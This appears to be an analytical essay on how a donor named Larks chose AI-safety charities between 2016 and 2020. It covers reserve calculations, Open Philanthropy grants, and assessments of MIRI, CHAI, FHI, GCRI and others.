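| 2017 | MIRI and GCRI; a much smaller gift to AI Impacts | MIRI was still irreplaceable, and GCRI was very productive for its budget |
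| 2018 | CHAI and GCRI; planned gifts to individual researchers for work already done | CHAI's research was good and plentiful, and GCRI was cheap and could grow at low risk |
| 2020 | CHAI and the LTFF; probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | CHAI could use more money, and the other two reached work that was hard to fund directly |

Larks wrote in 2020 of giving to the LTFF "again", so Larks probably chose the fund in 2019 too. Larks doesn't mention Open Philanthropy in any of the four decoded passages, so we have to infer its influence from what Larks wrote about budgets, reserves and room for more funding.

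### How a long grant changes a charity's reserves

In 2018 Larks estimated how many years a charity's reserves would last with this formula:

reserves = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

Suppose a charity has $500,000 in cash and an annual budget of $1 million, or half a year of reserves. A foundation then promises it $1.5 million in equal parts over three years. If we add the whole grant to the cash, the charity has $2 million, or two years of reserves. If we instead treat the grant as $500,000 of committed annual funding, the cash has to cover only the other $500,000 of the budget, so it lasts one year. Doing both gives four years, but counts the same money twice.

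One year is the most useful answer, because the charity will run short then if nobody else gives. It will have spent its cash, with $1 million of the grant still unpaid. Counting that $1 million as reserves gives another full year of funding, even though the charity can pay for only half of its planned work. A long grant can therefore make a charity's need for money look less urgent than it is. Larks' 2018 estimate for CHAI included grants that funders had promised but not yet paid. The simpler formula in the later reviews avoids double counting by not deducting committed funding, but it still has this problem.

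Larks thought a year of reserves was enough, because money in the bank could be paying for research now and future donations can pay for future work. Larks also worried about a cautious charity that cuts its activities to make its money last. If donors respond by giving it less, it may cut its activities again, until its budget reaches zero and their donations have gone to groups that spend the money sooner.

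The reader who objected to this rule pointed out that 18 months of reserves would give a charity at least six months to recover from a bad annual fundraiser. Larks had assumed that a charity with a year's money at the start of December could survive until the next December without raising anything, and that donors could rescue it then. Larks conceded that 18 months might be fairer and used roughly that figure in the 2020 review.

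The 2018 estimates show that reserves alone had little effect on the choice. GCRI's figure below is its cash divided by its target budget. CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at Cambridge.

| Charity | Annual budget | Reserves | Did Larks choose it in 2018? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | about $3m | about 2 years | Yes |
| MIRI | about $4.8m | about 1.5 years | No |
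| CSER | about $1m | about 1.25 years | No |
| AI Impacts | about $360,000 | just over 1 year | No |
| GCRI | about $500,000 | about 0.6 years | Yes |
| Ought | about $1m | about 0.5 years | No |

A donor who simply followed the reserves would have given to Ought first and CHAI last.

### CHAI

CHAI was only a few months old when Larks published the 2016 review, and all the papers on its website seemed to date from before it opened. It had over $5 million from Open Philanthropy, FHI, the Leverhulme Trust (a British research funder) and CITRIS, a technology institute at the University of California. Larks reasoned that if CHAI could not produce much research with that, more money was unlikely to help, and if it could, donors would soon have research to judge. But Larks acknowledged that a new group might need a certain amount to attract a critical mass of talented people, in which case the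 last $100,000 could matter a great deal.

In 2017 CHAI was not looking for more money, so Larks covered it only briefly, but liked its research and could imagine funding it if that changed. Larks first examined CHAI in detail in the 2018 review, was impressed by the quality and quantity of its work, and thought it had more room for funding than FHI.

The starting grants therefore seem to have delayed Larks' support by about two years. However, Larks' 2016 argument would have applied to $5 million from any source, and CHAI's lack of a track record was a reason to wait even without the grants. The grants presumably also helped pay for the research that later persuaded Larks, which fits Larks' comparison of new charities to startups.

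Larks chose CHAI even though its location in Berkeley should have counted slightly against it. Larks mildly preferred projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which Larks considered expensive and dysfunctional. Larks also thought many funders were biased towards groups there.

Larks chose CHAI again in 2020, although it had more reserves than Larks thought a charity needed. Its cash and promised funding came to about $3.9 million, or about 1.8 years of its planned $2.2 million budget. Larks still judged that, of the groups doing first-class technical research, CHAI could most credibly benefit from more money. Larks' main worries were that Rohin Shah, one of CHAI's strongest researchers, was leaving for DeepMind and that academic institutes can get distracted from their original purpose.

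### FHI

In 2016 Larks was more confident in the usefulness of FHI's research than of MIRI's, because FHI's work addressed the problem of AI safety more directly. FHI spent about £1.1 million that year, or roughly $1.4 million. In 2017 FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the comparison. Larks was disappointed, because FHI had published an impressive list of papers and would have been a strong candidate, depending on its finances.

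Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant of $13.4 million over three years changed FHI's finances. It came to about $4.5 million a year, more than three times what FHI spent in 2016. The foundation's explanation of the grant was even shorter than the previous year's and far less detailed than the 2016 assessment of MIRI. Larks thought it would be little help to other donors.

FHI did not answer Larks' emails about donations in 2018, and Larks had the impression that it needed talented people more than money. Larks still thought its research was very high quality and suggested it could be a good place to work.

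Larks also had a reason for not giving that was unrelated to Open Philanthropy. Oxford apparently required its institutes to have the money for a researcher's whole contract before hiring them. Larks learned this from the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research group, where contracts lasted four or five years. Hiring someone for five years at $100,000 a year would therefore require $500,000 at the start. A $10,000 gift may sit unused until the institute finds the rest, whereas a foundation can provide the whole sum at once. Larks thought this significantly raised the effective cost of funding research at Oxford, but noted that hiring in the Bay Area was expensive too.

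FHI is the most likely case of an Open Philanthropy grant leading Larks to give elsewhere, though the hiring rule and the shortage of talent might have been enough to do so without the grant. In 2020 Larks grouped FHI with DeepMind and OpenAI as places that did excellent work but were unlikely to benefit from more donations. After Larks published that review, FHI told Larks that it could not share its financial information but would still appreciate donations. This does not show that small gifts would lead to more research.

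### MIRI

MIRI was Larks' first choice in 2016, largely because of logical induction and because Larks believed nobody else would do MIRI's work if it stopped. Larks was less sure the work would matter, since researchers might build advanced AI in a way that made MIRI's approach irrelevant. In 2017 Larks called MIRI a long-shot bet on MIRI's own view of how AI would develop, but still considered it basically irreplaceable. Larks donated to MIRI that year despite Open Philanthropy's new three-year grant.

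In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Larks had expected MIRI to do secret research in addition to its public work, but found that it had published essentially nothing that year apart from some blog posts and a few papers written with others.

Larks took the case for secrecy seriously, because without it researchers might avoid work that could be dangerous to publish. If the world needed such research, somebody would have to do it in secret, and Larks was not sure anyone was much better suited than MIRI. But a charity's staff might keep quiet because they enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something wrong. Hiding the best work could also make the field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

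Donors could accept secrecy if they trusted the researchers' moral code completely. Larks did not trust MIRI, or many of the other organisations, that much. Larks also asked, but did not answer, whether donors could rely on MIRI's employees to leak any wrongdoing without leaking dangerous research.

In the decoded passage, Larks wrote that after many years of donations it was impossible to give to MIRI "in good faith" without disclosure. Larks then added that MIRI had large reserves and a larger budget than any other charity in the review, except perhaps FHI. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of that budget, so its money probably strengthened the case for stopping, but Larks put the lack of disclosure first, which suggests that Larks would have stopped anyway.

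By 2020 MIRI had more than $13 million in cash and promised funding, or about 2.1 years of reserves. Larks thought MIRI had good people and the little work it released was strong, but would not endorse funding a large organisation for many years without tangible evidence. So MIRI's size was part of the objection to its secrecy, and Larks might have accepted less evidence from a smaller group. Open Philanthropy had continued to fund MIRI over the same two years.

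Shortly after Larks published the 2020 review, MIRI announced that it was changing direction because its main line of research since 2017 had not made much progress. Some staff were leaving as a result. The announcement supports Larks' caution, since donors who kept giving had no good way to see the problem for themselves. But they might not have spotted it sooner if MIRI had published more, because this kind of research is hard to judge even when it is public.

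### GCRI

GCRI spent about $170,000 in 2016, roughly a tenth of MIRI's budget, and about $117,000 in 2017, after its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended. Larks called the 2017 figure "shockingly low considering their productivity". A GCRI paper on how to promote AI safety without alienating AI researchers had significantly influenced Larks' thinking.

A commenter who worked with FHI and CSER argued under the 2016 review that GCRI was in a worse position than some of the other charities to get money from major funders. The commenter said GCRI had therefore never had the chance to show what it could do with a larger budget and more security, and that a donation would help to find out. The commenter repeated the argument more strongly in 2017. Another reader had given to GCRI in 2016 and switched to MIRI in 2017 after working there, but wanted both to get more money.

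By 2018 only Seth Baum worked full time at GCRI, which wanted to raise $1.5 million over three years, mainly to employ its three key people full time. Larks considered this a fairly safe way to grow, because donors already knew the quality of these people's work. The risk was that a small group's early productivity may depend on its founders and fall as it expands.

GCRI's reserves were hard to compare with those of other charities. It had about $280,000, including $250,000 from a recent gift. Some charities had reported their finances to Larks before that gift arrived, and every charity looks better funded as the December giving season goes on. The money would have covered two years at its 2018 rate of spending, but little more than half a year at the rate it hoped to reach. Larks concluded that GCRI was still more short of money than most of the others.

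Larks also compared GCRI with CSER, since both studied several kinds of catastrophe and mostly wrote about strategy. GCRI spent about $140,000 in 2018, about a seventh of CSER's annual budget, and Larks was not sure that GCRI had produced less. CSER's director replied with a list of 14 further publications and explained that most of its researchers had started in 2016, so papers were only then appearing at a normal rate. Many of these papers were about subjects such as biodiversity, but the reply still weakens Larks' comparison, which depended on total output. GCRI had told Larks some things in confidence that may have affected Larks' decision, so readers cannot fully check it.

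The first three reviews mention no Open Philanthropy grant to GCRI. Its lack of a major funder made a small gift more valuable, but Larks chose it mainly for how much it produced per dollar. By 2020 GCRI had about $600,000, or 1.5 years of reserves, and Larks did not mention GCRI in that year's decision.

### AI Impacts, Ought and gifts beyond the main charities

AI Impacts did not need more money in 2016 because it had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. Grants from large funders other than Open Philanthropy could therefore also take a small charity off Larks' list. A year later AI Impacts had a budget of about $60,000 and had surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about when AI might outperform people. Larks made it a small donation that year. In 2018 it planned to quadruple its spending by hiring. Larks thought this was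 riskier than GCRI's plan, and AI Impacts already had enough money to try it.

Larks was "torn" about giving to Ought in 2018 but thought that some other groups needed money slightly more. This is surprising, because Ought had only half a year of reserves. The reason may be that Ought had applied to renew its Open Philanthropy grant, since a donor who expected the renewal would see less need to give. Larks did not give this reason, though, and also admitted to understanding Ought's work less well than that of other groups.

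Researchers in the field usually had either a job or nothing, and funders paid in advance for work that might never succeed. In response, Larks planned to reward individual researchers for good work after it appeared, without asking anyone to apply. A donor who does this can judge the result and doesn't need to guess a charity's reserves or wait for a foundation's decision, but the researcher needs another source of income while doing the work.

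The 2020 gifts to BERI and the LTFF also went outside the main charities. BERI pays for engineers, assistants and other things that university groups, including CHAI, FHI and CSER, find difficult to arrange through their universities. Larks thought funding BERI could strengthen academic research while keeping more focus on AI safety than a direct grant might. In 2018 BERI had asked Larks to remove its section from the review, and Larks had withdrawn any suggestion that it was a good place to give. By 2020 BERI was seeking public donations and had about a year of reserves. Larks' remaining concern was that it depended heavily on its new leader, Sawyer Bernath, whom Larks knew very little about. Apart from the LTFF, Larks knew of no practical way for small donors to fund very small projects.
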